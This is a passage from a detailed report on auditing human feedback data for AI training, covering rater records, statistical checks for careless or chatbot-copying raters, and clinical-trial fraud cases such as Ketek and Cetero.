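|---|---|---|
| Rater | R-2081 | Whether this rater was authorised, and what else they judged |
| Recruited by | Subcontractor S-2 | Which company vetted the rater |
| Instructions | Version 2 | Which rules applied |
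| Prompt and answers | Full text, and the model version behind each answer | What R-2081 was comparing |
| Order on screen | A on the left, B on the right | Whether the rater favours one side |
| Opened and submitted | 10:02:10 and 10:04:20 UTC | Whether there was time to read |
| Choice | 2 out of 5 (A somewhat better) | Whether the delivered row matches |
| Edits | Changed from 3 to 2 at 10:03:55 | Whether the rater hesitated |
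| Reason | More polite, and it helps people who need the lift | Whether it fits the answers and the rules |
| Tools | Spellchecker allowed, chatbots forbidden; R-2081 declared no chatbot | What the rater promised |
| Review | R-2114 accepted it at 15:31 UTC, having seen the first choice | Whether the second opinion was independent |
| Lot | Week 3 of 6 | Which delivery included it |

R-2081 was working under version 2, before the lab added its rule against invented facts. A reviewer who sees the version number will therefore not mistake a careful judgement for a careless one.

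The order in which answers are shown matters because some raters favour whichever appears first. Many files list the winning answer before the losing one, which makes it impossible to tell whether a rater kept choosing the answer on the left.

If reviewer R-2114 had disagreed with the rater, the software should have kept the rater's choice and added the reviewer's beside it. A vendor whose reviewers overwrite raters' choices can deliver data in which raters and reviewers appear to agree every time. The review entry also needs to record whether R-2114 had seen the rater's choice, because people who have seen an answer may go along with it.

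The record omits screenshots, keystrokes and the rater's location, because the lab can verify the label without them.

### Documentation for whole datasets

Most proposals for better documentation of training data cover whole datasets rather than individual labels. In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues circulated *Datasheets for Datasets*, inspired by the sheets that come with electronic components. Its questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how the data was collected, who collected it and how much they were paid.

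*CrowdWorkSheets*, which Mark Díaz and colleagues published in 2022, focuses on the people who label data. It has questions for dataset makers about how they wrote the task, chose the annotators and platform, and analysed disagreement. The answers would help a buyer decide whether a dataset suits its purpose, but they wouldn't help it find R-2081's labels after discovering that the CV was false.

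Milagros Miceli and colleagues shifted attention from the finished dataset to the process that produces it. For *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), they worked for two and a half years with data workers at companies in Argentina and Bulgaria, conducting 33 interviews and five design workshops. They argue that documentation should serve the workers' needs as well as the client's. This can also make the records more accurate. If recording an unclear instruction helps R-2081 get an answer from the lab, R-2081 has a reason to fill in the record properly.

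A lab needs both datasheets and label records. A datasheet can include the lab's reason for wanting property managers' opinions, which no individual label contains. But if a vendor claims in its datasheet that 40 managers judged the notices, the lab can check by counting the managers in the label records.

Public preference datasets vary a lot in what they record. Anthropic's 2022 release of comparisons between chatbot answers gives a chosen and a rejected conversation for each pair, but omits rater codes, times, display order and the original eight-point ratings. OpenAI's comparisons of summaries include a code for each worker, the batch, and the source of each summary. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 includes individual scores and reasons, but no code that links one rater's judgements across pairs.

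A 2023 release from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare anonymous chatbots, includes a code for each voter, the time of each vote and the position of both answers. Nobody vetted the voters, so these details don't show whether they were experts. Labs may keep fuller records privately and remove details before publication to protect raters. The public files mainly show that recording a worker code or a time is technically easy.

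### Who keeps the records

In a clinical trial, the sponsor receives a code for each participant, and the site can trace it to a person. Under a comparable control for feedback data, the vendor gives the lab a code for each rater, such as R-2081, and keeps the key that links codes to names. The code should stay the same across all of one lab's lots so that the lab can find the rater's earlier work. The vendor should use a different code for each customer so that two labs can't combine their files to build a profile of the rater.

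The vendor has a reason to make its data look better after a complaint, so it shouldn't have sole control of the original records. It could send the lab a copy every day or, if that isn't practical, a cryptographic hash, which is a short string calculated from the day's file. Changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the lab could later tell whether someone had altered the file. The lab can't use a hash to detect alterations made before the vendor calculated it, so daily hashes are much better than a single one at the end of a six-week contract.

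At five kilobytes each, 100,000 label records take up only about 500 megabytes. The contract might require both companies to keep them until two years after the lab retires the last model trained on the lot, so the lab also has to know which models were trained on it. The key linking IDs to people is more sensitive, and the vendor might delete it two years after the final delivery unless an investigation is under way. After that, the lab could still find all of R-2081's labels but could no longer identify the person who made them.

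Records also disappear by accident. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* reports that monitors who went back to verify data from the ICON6 cancer trial couldn't retrieve 12 patients' notes. A vendor can also go out of business, as Sama's liquidation showed. The lab would then have its copy of the label records but neither the key nor the vetting records.

An escrow copy solves this problem. The vendor deposits an encrypted copy of the key and the vetting records with an independent company, and updates it with every lot. The escrow company releases the copy to the lab only in circumstances the contract specifies, such as the vendor's insolvency or its refusal of an agreed audit. Raters should know about the arrangement before they start. Once a year, the escrow company should trace a few codes to check that the copy works. Otherwise the lab might not discover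 a missing password until after the vendor has closed.

### What a complete log can't show

R-2081's record could satisfy every requirement in the table even if R-2081 never thought about the notices. The software logs that the page was open for 2 minutes 10 seconds, but R-2081 may have spent two of those minutes doing something else. The declaration about chatbots is a promise, which R-2081 may not have kept.

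Clinical records have the same weakness. A nurse who invents a reading and writes it into the chart creates a source record that matches the database. *Source Data Verification (SDV) quality in clinical research* criticises the habit of inferring that data are correct because someone has checked them against the source.

Logging can also change what raters do. If the vendor rejects judgements that take less than a minute, a careless rater will learn to wait a minute before clicking. An experienced property manager who spots the invented cable in 20 seconds will have to wait too, and may not be paid for the extra time.

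Even so, the log gives the lab something specific to investigate. The lab can ask the vendor to call rater R-2081 and go through three of the pairs, or look up everything else that R-2081 judged that week. Sometimes the log alone can refute a vendor's claim. If one account submits a judgement every two minutes for 30 hours without a break, a single careful person did not do the work. Ordinary working hours prove very little, because a rater can also guess at random during them.

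## Statistical checks on delivered labels

A few hundred records are often enough to show whether rater R-2081 read the lift notices or chose answers at random, though a single record is not. A rater who chooses at random between two options is right only about half the time on questions with a clear answer, and agrees with other raters only about half the time. A lab can run most of these checks on the delivered file, and needs little from the vendor beyond stable rater codes and some duplicated work.

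### Gold questions

To a rater, a good gold question looks like any other pair, but the lab has agreed the answer beforehand. If a rater gets each gold question right with probability $q$, the chance of getting at least $k$ out of $n$ right is

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{j=k}^{n} \binom{n}{j} q^j (1-q)^{n-j}$$

On a test of 20 two-choice questions with a pass mark of 14, someone who clicks at random passes 5.8% of the time, and a rater who is right 80% of the time fails 8.7% of the time. If a lab tests 200 raters, of whom 20 click at random and 180 are honest and right 80% of the time, it will flag about 19 of the random clickers and 16 of the honest raters. Almost half of the flagged raters have done nothing wrong, so a vendor that suspends all of them will lose careful raters.

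Doubling the number of questions helps a lot with these two groups:

| | 20 questions, pass mark 14 | 40 questions, pass mark 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Random clickers who pass | 5.8% | 1.9% |
| Raters right 80% of the time who fail | 8.7% | 1.9% |
| Clickers flagged, out of 20 | 19 | 20 |
| Honest raters flagged, out of 180 | 16 | 3 or 4 |
| Half-attentive raters who pass | 42% | 44% |

The last row is for a rater who guesses at random on half the pairs and is right on 80% of the others, for an overall accuracy of 65%. The longer test is no better at catching this rater, because 65% is close to the pass mark in both versions. A lab that wants to detect partial effort has to estimate each rater's accuracy instead, and 40 questions can estimate it only to within about 15 percentage points.

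Liu and colleagues model a rater's effort as θ, the share of pairs the rater really judges, and derive two requirements for gold questions. The answer should be close to certain, because missing a question on which careful people disagree is not evidence of carelessness. The question should also resemble the ordinary work, or raters will save their attention for the gold questions. They suggest using a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred, because a small set is easier for raters to game. To find candidates cheaply, they select the pairs for which a reward model gives probabilities closest to 0 or 1, and suggest that experts check the shortlist.

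In a test on Prolific, 90 people each judged nine pairs and earned a bonus for getting both gold questions right. Half saw gold questions that looked like the other pairs, while the rest saw questions that told them which answer to select, a common attention check in surveys. With the ordinary-looking questions, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other seven pairs and people who failed were right on 81.1%. With the attention checks, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The ordinary-looking questions better distinguished accurate people from less accurate ones, but an 11-point gap is less than one of the seven pairs per person, and only 45 people took each version.

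### Agreement between raters

A lab can also have two people judge the same pair, which needs no agreed answer. OpenAI reported that its InstructGPT raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Since two coin tossers would agree half the time, this is less impressive than it sounds. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a measure, kappa, that corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

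Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the software shuffles the answers so that A and B win equally often, $p_e$ is $0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$. Kappa is then $(0.73 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.46$, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement.

Correcting agreement for chance matters most when one answer dominates. Suppose raters check notices for invented facts and pass 90% of them. Two raters who read nothing and pass a random 90% to look normal would still agree on about $0.9^2 + 0.1^2$, or 82%, of the notices. If the observed agreement is 85%, kappa is therefore only 0.17.

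Now suppose a tenth of all preference labels become coin tosses, scattered evenly among the raters. Both labels on a pair are genuine 81% of the time, so agreement becomes

$$0.81 \times 0.73 + 0.19 \times 0.5 \approx 0.686$$

The lab has to notice a fall from 73% to about 68.6%. If it accepts a false alarm in 5% of sound lots and wants an 80% chance of catching the problem, it needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.73 \times 0.27} + 0.84\sqrt{0.686 \times 0.314}}{0.73 - 0.686}\right)^2 \approx 660$$

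doubly rated pairs, using unrounded figures. This treats the 73% as exactly known. To compare one week's lot with the previous week's, the lab would need more than 1,300 pairs from each, because both percentages are then uncertain.

Random labels are far easier to detect when they come from a few raters. If a tenth of the raters click at random, a random rater agrees with colleagues on 50% of shared pairs, while a careful rater agrees on about 71%. By the same standard, 32 shared pairs per rater are enough to tell them apart. A lab that calculates only one agreement figure for the whole batch loses this advantage.

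Agreement can also fall even when the raters are not at fault. For instance, as the lab's model improves, its two answers to a prompt may become harder to rank. The lab can check for this by mixing a fixed set of old pairs into every lot. If agreement also falls on those pairs, the raters are more likely to be the cause.

### Sampling a lot before accepting it

Some faults are easy for an inspector to recognise, such as a reason that describes the wrong notice, a choice that breaks a written rule, or a rater who isn't on the authorised list. The lab can check for these using acceptance sampling, which engineers at Bell Telephone Laboratories developed for factory goods in the 1920s. The buyer inspects a random sample and uses the result to accept or reject the whole lot.

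If a share $f$ of the records is faulty, the chance of finding no faults in $n$ records is $(1-f)^n$. With 300 records and a fault rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A sample of 300 with no faults therefore puts the fault rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, whether the lot contains 10,000 records or a million.

Rejecting every lot with a fault in a sample of 300 records would be harsh, since even a lot with a fault rate of 0.1% would fail 26% of the time. If the rule allows up to three faults in the sample, the lab accepts about 99% of lots with a fault rate of 0.3% and about 6% of lots with a rate of 2.5%. The lab and the vendor can agree on such a rule before the first delivery, when neither knows which of them it will favour.

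The lab should draw its own random sample and sample rare subjects separately. If 40 of 10,000 records concern drug interactions, a random sample of 300 has about a 30% chance of containing none of them. Because there are only 40, the lab could have a pharmacist read them all.

### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Simple agreement treats every rater as equally reliable. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate raters' error rates and the right answers at the same time, which they tried on anaesthetists' assessments of patients. A simple version works like this:

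1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a provisional answer.
2. Count how often each rater says A or B when the provisional answer is A, and again when it is B.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability of each answer, so that reliable raters count for more.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the figures settle.

Suppose the method has settled on accuracies of 90%, 60% and 60% for three raters. The first picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B were equally likely to begin with, the probability of A is

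$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4}{0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6} = 0.8$$

so the method backs the one good rater against the majority.

The method assumes that every question has a right answer and that raters make their mistakes independently. The first assumption is doubtful for the lift notices. If most property managers put tact first, the method will rate a careful manager as error-prone for putting accuracy first. The second assumption fails when several raters use the same shortcut, and the method then counts their agreement as evidence of skill.

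Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller and colleagues introduced in 2005, scores raters on how well their answers predict other raters' answers, so it doesn't require a known right answer. A common version takes the rate at which two raters agree on the same pair of responses and subtracts the rate at which one rater's answer on one pair matches the other's answer on a different pair. If two careful raters agree 73% of the time on the same pair and match 50% of the time on different pairs, they score $0.73 - 0.5 = 0.23$. Someone who always picks A scores zero, because that answer matches a colleague's equally often in both cases. But two raters who use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer response, can outscore two careful ones.

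### Repeated pairs and how to pay for them

A lab can also check a rater's consistency by showing them the same pair twice, well apart, and seeing whether their choice changes. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares this method with the usual practice of having an expert judge some of the rater's pairs. It shares some authors with the gold-question paper and uses the same coin-tossing model.

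An expert's choice matches the rater's with probability

$$\frac{1 + c\,\theta}{2}$$

where $c$ is the average of $4(p - \tfrac12)(p_e - \tfrac12)$ over the pairs, $p$ is the chance that a careful rater prefers the first answer, and $p_e$ is the chance that the expert does. On close calls $c$ is small, so effort barely shows. A rater's two answers to a repeated pair match with probability

$$\frac{1 + (1-\delta)\,\theta}{2}$$

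where a careful rater changes their mind $\delta/2$ of the time. This formula doesn't depend on how other people see the pair. The table uses invented values to compare a fully attentive rater with one who tosses a coin on a fifth of the pairs, to the same statistical standard as before.

| Check | Matches at full attention | Matches at 80% attention | Items needed per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, on pairs that split careful people 75 to 25 | 62.5% | 60% | About 2,300 |
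| Repeat, if careful raters change 5% of answers | 95% | 86% | About 50 |
| Repeat, if careful raters change 20% of answers | 80% | 74% | About 290 |

Real lots include easier pairs than those in the first row. For three of four public datasets, Liu, Wang and colleagues calculated that an expert would need to check at least 100 to 500 items per rater to reach a reasonable error rate, even with perfect knowledge of how people's preferences divide. They point out that a company that can afford experts for that much checking could have them do the labelling instead.

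The case for repeating items depends on careful labelers seldom changing their answers. The calculations use assumed rates of such changes, not measured ones. The table's last row applies to the radiologists who contradicted their own readings about a fifth of the time.

In the paper's model of pay, the lab offers a contract, the rater chooses θ, and the lab sees only the results of $n$ checked items. Raters dislike both effort and income that depends on luck, so a lab with an unreliable check has to pay them extra to accept the risk. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how much worse off the lab is than if it could observe θ directly. With an all-or-nothing bonus, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. If pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed, it shrinks in proportion to $1/n$, and they prove that no contract can improve on that rate. At these rates, checking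 100 items instead of 25 cuts the shortfall to about two fifths under the bonus and to a quarter when pay rises with the share passed.

The bonus does worse because raters respond to it. If a rater's effort were fixed, lengthening the test would quickly make the result almost certain. But a rater who knows the pass mark can ease off until they are only just likely to pass, so luck still affects the result. In the gold-question paper, Liu and colleagues extend this result to a broad class of tests. They also note that a bonus still has some appeal, because a pass mark gives the lab clearer control over the effort it gets.

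This model assumes that raters can slack only by choosing at random. A rater whose pay depends on repeating earlier answers would do better to choose the longer notice every time, which takes a second and always gives the same answer.

### How trials look for invented data

Drug trials face a worse kind of cheating, in which a site makes up readings or even whole patients and their charts. In central statistical monitoring, the sponsor's statisticians compare data from all the sites and look for any site whose numbers are unlike the rest.

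*Central statistical monitoring in clinical trials* (Kirkwood and Hackshaw, 2011) describes programs that search for suspicious rounding, visits dated on weekends or holidays, values too close to the average, and measurements with odd correlations. The managers of an observational study, *Efficacy and safety of moxifloxacin in community acquired pneumonia*, considered fabrication the greatest risk to their data. They looked for centres that enrolled several patients on one day, gave them identical patterns of visits, or reported few missing values and few adverse events. Unusually tidy data may come from a well-run centre or from fabrication.

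The review *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management* reports that American and European regulators both recommend such monitoring. Early versions tracked a few warning signs at each trial site, such as a high number of missing visits, while fuller versions test many variables together.

*Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known test of the idea, which used a large trial where investigators had already confirmed fraud at one centre by other means. An analyst who didn't know which centre it was received the database. The software flagged five centres as atypical and ranked the fraudulent one second. It would have flagged that centre after only a quarter of its data had arrived. This is a good result, but it comes from one trial with a known fraud, and several of the team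 worked for the company that sells the software. Because the software also flagged four other centres, a flag should lead to a visit before anyone makes an accusation.

The review *Dynamic methods for ongoing assessment of site-level risk in risk-based monitoring* notes that a small clinical trial site may not provide enough data for a reliable comparison. This is less of a problem with data vendors, because a rater can easily produce hundreds of labels. Suppose the software shuffles the answers' positions and a rater picks the left one in 240 of 400 pairs. If position didn't affect the rater's choices, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 16,000 times. The lab can run similar comparisons on time per pair, the share of ties, and how often the longer answer wins.

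Comparing raters with one another to find outliers will flag some honest raters by chance if the lab runs enough tests. Ten tests on each of 200 honest raters, at the usual 5% threshold, would produce about 100 false alarms, so the lab needs a much stricter threshold. The tests can also flag legitimate differences, since a rater who gets the hardest prompts will be slower than everyone else. They also miss bad habits that most of the workforce shares, because they only detect outliers.

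### Raters who copy a good model

Most of these checks assume that careless raters answer randomly, so they can miss a rater who pastes every pair into a good chatbot and copies its choice. If the chatbot gets 95% of gold questions right, this rater fails the 20-question test about once in 30,000 attempts, while an honest rater who is right 80% of the time fails about once in 12. Selecting gold questions with a reward model makes the test even easier for the copying rater to pass, because it favours questions that models tend to get right.

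Copying from a chatbot can also raise agreement. Suppose a third of the raters copy from the same one, roughly the share of crowd workers that studies found using chatbots for writing tasks. If two copiers always agree and every other pair of raters still agrees 73% of the time, overall agreement rises to 76% and kappa from 0.46 to 0.52. The Dawid–Skene method may give the copiers the most weight. Repeating pairs won't reveal the copying either if the chatbot gives the same answer both times.

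*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) adapts peer prediction to detect raters who copy a model's answers, even when they only click a label and write no text. The lab has a model label the same pairs, then compares the raters' labels with each other, separately for the pairs the model labelled A and the pairs it labelled B. The score shows whether two raters' labels share any information beyond what the model would have supplied.

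In an invented example, the lab's model labelled 100 pairs A. A copier who used the same model also chose A on all 100, while a careful colleague chose A on 80. The copier therefore matches the colleague 80% of the time, whether the lab compares their labels on the same pair or on two different ones, and scores zero. Two careful raters who each chose A on 80 pairs would agree on 68% of them by chance. They actually agree on 76%, because both noticed some of the same flaws that the model missed, so they score the difference, 0.08.

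The team tested the method on two collections of human labels, one about toxic comments and the other about preferences between chatbot answers. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels shared more information with a human's labels than two experts' labels shared with each other. After the team controlled for a second set of GPT-4 labels, the two experts' labels shared more.

Zhang and colleagues then replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth of the raters copied GPT-4, up to a fifth clicked at random, and up to a fifth nearly always gave the most common label. The table shows the results for the preference data. The middle column gives the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen original rater above a randomly chosen cheat, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

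| Method | Average | Level exceeded in 90% of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agreement | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.68 | 0.41 |
| Ordinary peer prediction | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Peer prediction that allows for the lab's model | 0.85 | 0.77 |

The older methods sometimes did worse than guessing, ranking cheats above genuine raters. They often did better than the new method when nobody copied a model, so a lab has reason to run both. Having the model label half the pairs was usually enough to beat ordinary peer prediction.

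The method's weaknesses matter more now than they did in these experiments. It works best when the lab uses the same model as the cheating raters. The lab can only guess which model that is, though it could try several. The models in the study were much weaker than today's, and as models come to notice the same flaws as careful raters, those raters' labels contain less extra information for the score to detect. The theory also gives much weaker assurance about raters who form an opinion first and then blend it with the model's. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies impractical, but a rater who asks a chatbot only about the hard pairs is doing something similar, and that seems to me an ordinary temptation.

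Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for inattentive people without using gold questions or repeats. They show users answers from two models, one stronger than the other. Attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer a share $\mu$ of the time, and random guessing pulls a user's share towards 50%. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time may be fully attentive if $\mu$ is 0.6, or attentive to only a fifth of the pairs if $\mu$ is 1. The lab therefore has to estimate $\mu$ separately, and Cai and Li suggest that engineers or language experts label a few tens of samples. That seems too few, because with 50 samples an estimate of 60% has a standard error of seven points and is only ten points above 50%. The method would also miss people who copy a chatbot's choices, since a good chatbot usually prefers the stronger model's answer too.

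*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) examines whether a model's labels can pass for a person's in subjectivity as well as correctness. On any task where they can, a lab needs evidence beyond the labels to identify a lone annotator who copies from a model.

### Consistent raters can still mislead

Even without chatbots, a consistent answer may not be meaningful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that labs often train on answers that reflect no real preference. They draw on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on matters they had never considered, then gave different ones when asked again.

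They looked for the same thing in PRISM, a public dataset in which people score chatbot answers out of 100. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with an offer of help three times, and scored the identical exchange 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to much the same request in different words. Across three pairs of requests that the team considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired scores differed by more than 30 points. Choices between two notices may well be more consistent than scores on a long scale, but these results still cast doubt on the assumption that attentive people seldom change their answers.

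The team reports that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority verdict on whether a request is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. To measure consistency, they compared how much a person's scores varied within each theme, such as privacy, with how much random sets of that person's scores varied. The more consistent half of the raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful on average.

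The appendix suggests a smaller effect. In simulated panels of five, the verdict changed on 17 prompts when the panel came only from the consistent half of raters, and on 11 when it came only from the inconsistent half. PluriHarms has 150 prompts, so the 18.6% appears to combine the two results. If so, filtering out inconsistent raters would have changed about 11% of verdicts (17 of 150).

That is still a lot for safety data, and it isn't clear that the new verdicts are better. The measure counts all variation within a theme as inconsistency, so it penalises a rater who carefully distinguishes a mild privacy question from a serious one. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model. A lab that filtered this way could make its chatbot stricter while believing it had only removed noise.

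Consistency checks also miss raters who consistently apply the wrong standard. If a rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative" and the lab meant "kind", the rater will still do very well on repeated pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, or testing whether different groups of people apply them differently.

They still recommend repeats as a cheap first check. They advise repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater. This is enough to catch someone who clicks at random, who would match their own earlier answers on 15 or more of 20 repeats only 2% of the time, but too few to measure partial effort.

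### What a lot rewards

A lab can also examine a batch of labels as a whole, rather than rater by rater, to find out what a model would learn from it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this that doesn't require guessing in advance what to look for.

The method first turns each answer in a pair into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then breaks these differences into 32 recurring features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis", and the team discards descriptions that fail a test on new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred, after allowing for length.

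Here are some of the results for three public datasets:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena (votes by visitors to a website) | Refuses the request | −31 points |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 points |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's 2022 comparisons) | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 points |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 points |

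A lab that mixed the LMArena dataset with Anthropic's would teach its model both to comply with harmful requests and to decline them. When Movva and colleagues relabelled the harmful examples in LMArena, a reward model's safety score rose by 37% with no loss in overall performance. Checks on individual raters would not have found this problem, since the voters may have been attentive, consistent and sincere.

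For the lift notices, a lab could compare the features raters favor with its written instructions, and check whether those features change from week to week. A sudden preference for bullet points in week 3 might mean that several raters had started asking the same chatbot. The analysis shows only correlations, so the raters' reasons may be different. On average, the features captured about two thirds of a reward model's improvement over guessing.

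The lists of numbers also capture style much better than truth. Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics problems, because the lists are unlikely to record whether an answer is correct. With their method, the lab could learn that its raters reward apologies and offers of help, but it would probably miss a preference for notices with invented cables.

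## Audits and inspections by outsiders

Statistical checks examine the file the vendor delivers, and a vendor that invents its raters competently can pass them. An outsider therefore has to visit the vendor and see how it produced the file. Drug companies and their regulators have inspected contractors this way for decades. In several well-known cases the inspectors noticed nothing wrong for years, and in one they noticed many problems but the sponsor carried on anyway.

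### Monitors, auditors and inspectors

In the blood pressure trial, three people might ask to see the same patient's chart. A monitor, who often works for the CRO, visits during the trial to check that the hospital is recording readings properly. An auditor works for the sponsor and checks whether the monitor's visits catch the mistakes they should. An inspector works for a regulator and has legal powers, so the hospital can't refuse the visit or choose which files the inspector sees.

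Clause 3.11.2 of the European Medicines Agency's edition of Good Clinical Practice separates the sponsor's audit from monitoring. The sponsor must choose auditors who are independent of the trial or process they examine, but these can be its own employees if they had no part in the work. The clause begins "When performed", so a sponsor may decide that a low-risk trial needs no audit.

A sponsor first chooses which contract research organization (CRO) to audit. It considers how much the trial matters to its application for approval, how many people are taking part, how complicated the trial is, what risks participants face and whether anyone has already found a problem. A CRO that supervises 40 hospitals testing the sponsor's main product would be near the top of the list.

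The auditors usually announce their visit some weeks ahead. They read the CRO's procedures and training records, then pick a few blood pressure readings from the database and trace each one back to a chart. They also check how the CRO responded to some of the monitors' reports, such as a report that one nurse was signing for another. At the end they discuss the findings with the CRO's managers and write a report, which commonly grades each finding as critical, major or minor. The CRO replies with explanations and dates by which it will fix the problems.

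The report normally stays with the sponsor. The standard advises regulators not to ask for audit reports routinely, to protect the independence and value of auditing. If auditors expected a regulator to read every report, they might write more cautiously, and managers might order fewer audits. A regulator can still ask for a report when it suspects a serious breach or during a court case. The drawback is that a sponsor can keep an alarming report to itself and do nothing about it.

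### How often anyone looks

*Strengthening clinical development activities and preparedness for vaccine manufacturers from emerging countries* (Viviani, Willems and Pagliusi, 2022) reports a 2021 survey of members of a manufacturers' association. Of the 26 companies that answered a question about auditing contract research organizations (CROs), 12 (46%) always audited them, 11 (42%) sometimes did and three (12%) never did. Only 13 of 25 companies had a written procedure for auditing a CRO. In the previous five years, a national regulator had inspected at least one trial site for 22 of the 25 companies, and an independent auditor had visited the trial sites of six.

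The last figure overstates how common inspections are, because one visit to one hospital is enough to count. In 2007 the inspector general of the US health department estimated that the FDA had inspected about 1% of trial sites between 2000 and 2005. That estimate is old, but regulators still inspect only a small share of sites, and most hospitals in a large trial are never inspected.

### Ketek: the warnings reached the sponsor

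Aventis made an antibiotic called Ketek. In Study 3014, ordinary doctors gave patients either Ketek or an established antibiotic, mainly so that Aventis could collect safety data. PPD, a contract research organization (CRO), monitored the sites. The FDA's *Warning Letter* (2007) to Sanofi-Aventis, the company formed by a later merger, describes what happened at the practice of Anne Kirkman Campbell, a solo doctor in rural Alabama.

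An investigator in an Aventis trial enrolled 407 patients in three months, though she had never run an FDA-regulated study. The protocol had recommended 4 to 50 patients per site. Aventis raised the maximum to 500 while she was enrolling but did not adjust the monitoring adequately.

PPD's monitors visited in November 2001, an Aventis auditor visited in January 2002, and the monitors returned in February. By early March, PPD had told Aventis about blood tests so alike that they might have come from one sample. On many days, 10 to 15 or more patients had joined the study within a minute of one another. Others had joined while the office was closed for lunch. One patient's signature on a consent form looked like the study coordinator's handwriting. The forms for the first 360 patients listed no adverse events.

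Aventis asked a statistician how likely the matching blood tests were to occur by chance. He couldn't settle what counted as a match, so he compared the Alabama site with the two other sites that had enrolled the most patients. One of them showed a similar pattern, and he concluded that nothing systematic was happening in Alabama. PPD's own analysis suggested instead that the other site might have the same problem. The FDA found no evidence that Aventis looked into that possibility. A lab that compares its raters only with one another likewise risks missing a problem they share.

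Aventis responded mostly with paperwork. Its staff and PPD's wrote more than 125 "memos to file" to record departures from the rules. A manager told the FDA that the memos were meant to train the doctor, but conceded that there was little value in training her after her patients had finished the study. A PPD monitor had telephoned the ethics board on 21 February 2002 and urged it to step in. The board did nothing, according to an opening statement in Vote Smart's transcript of a congressional hearing, *Hearing of the Oversight and Investigations Subcommittee*.

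Aventis submitted the study to the FDA in July 2002. That October, a routine FDA inspection raised the possibility that Kirkman Campbell had invented patients. She later pleaded guilty to mail fraud and was sentenced to 57 months in prison. Inspectors visited eight of the study's sites and judged the data from four unreliable. According to an FDA memo from March 2004, which Senator Grassley's office quoted in *Grassley slams FDA for citing fraudulent safety study*, nobody could vouch for the data from any site.

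The FDA approved Ketek the following month. Its commissioner later told Congress that the agency had disregarded Study 3014 by then, according to FDAnews' *Von Eschenbach Defends Agency Decisions Before House Subcommittee*. David Ross, the drug's former main reviewer, said the data to show it was safe "was just not there". In 2007 the FDA withdrew two of Ketek's three approved uses after reports of serious side effects.

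### Cetero: years of routine visits

Cetero Research's laboratory in Houston measured drug levels in people's blood. Makers of generic drugs need such measurements to show bioequivalence, meaning that the copy delivers the same amount of the active substance as the original. Cetero paid its chemists by the number of test runs they completed in a day, and some doubled or tripled their income by fitting in more runs. When a run failed its control test, the chemist was supposed to document the failure and start again, which took time and brought no extra pay.

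Patrick Stone, an FDA inspector, visited Cetero's laboratory many times over a decade. He often felt something was wrong, according to *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation published in Scientific American. Other laboratories gave him piles of paper about failed tests, while Cetero's files were clean and had gaps.

In April 2009 Cashton Briscoe, who operated one of the testing machines, told Cetero Research through a lawyer that chemists were falsifying data. He called the FDA in June. According to ProPublica, he had photographs and copies of altered documents, and knew of a hidden filing system for failed runs. Cetero Research (2011) maintained that it had discovered inaccurate dates and times itself and reported them voluntarily. The company did contact the FDA before the inspectors came back, but according to ProPublica's dates,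 Briscoe's letter and call came first.

In July 2011 the FDA announced that five years of Cetero Research's laboratory data were unreliable. The first of its three reasons was widespread falsification of dates and times, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA Notifies Pharmaceutical Companies that Studies Conducted by Cetero Research*. The agency later narrowed its demands, requiring drug companies to repeat or reanalyse studies from April 2005 to February 2008 and to commission an independent audit of those from March 2008 to August 2009.

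The FDA's *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* set much stricter terms than usual for those audits. The auditors had to follow a plan written by the FDA, with access to all of Cetero's raw electronic data, and cover all of Cetero's part in each study rather than a sample. The drug company then had to send the FDA the full report whatever the outcome, so the usual confidentiality didn't apply. But a company could use the auditor that Cetero had already hired.

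### GVK Biosciences: a tip and two inspections

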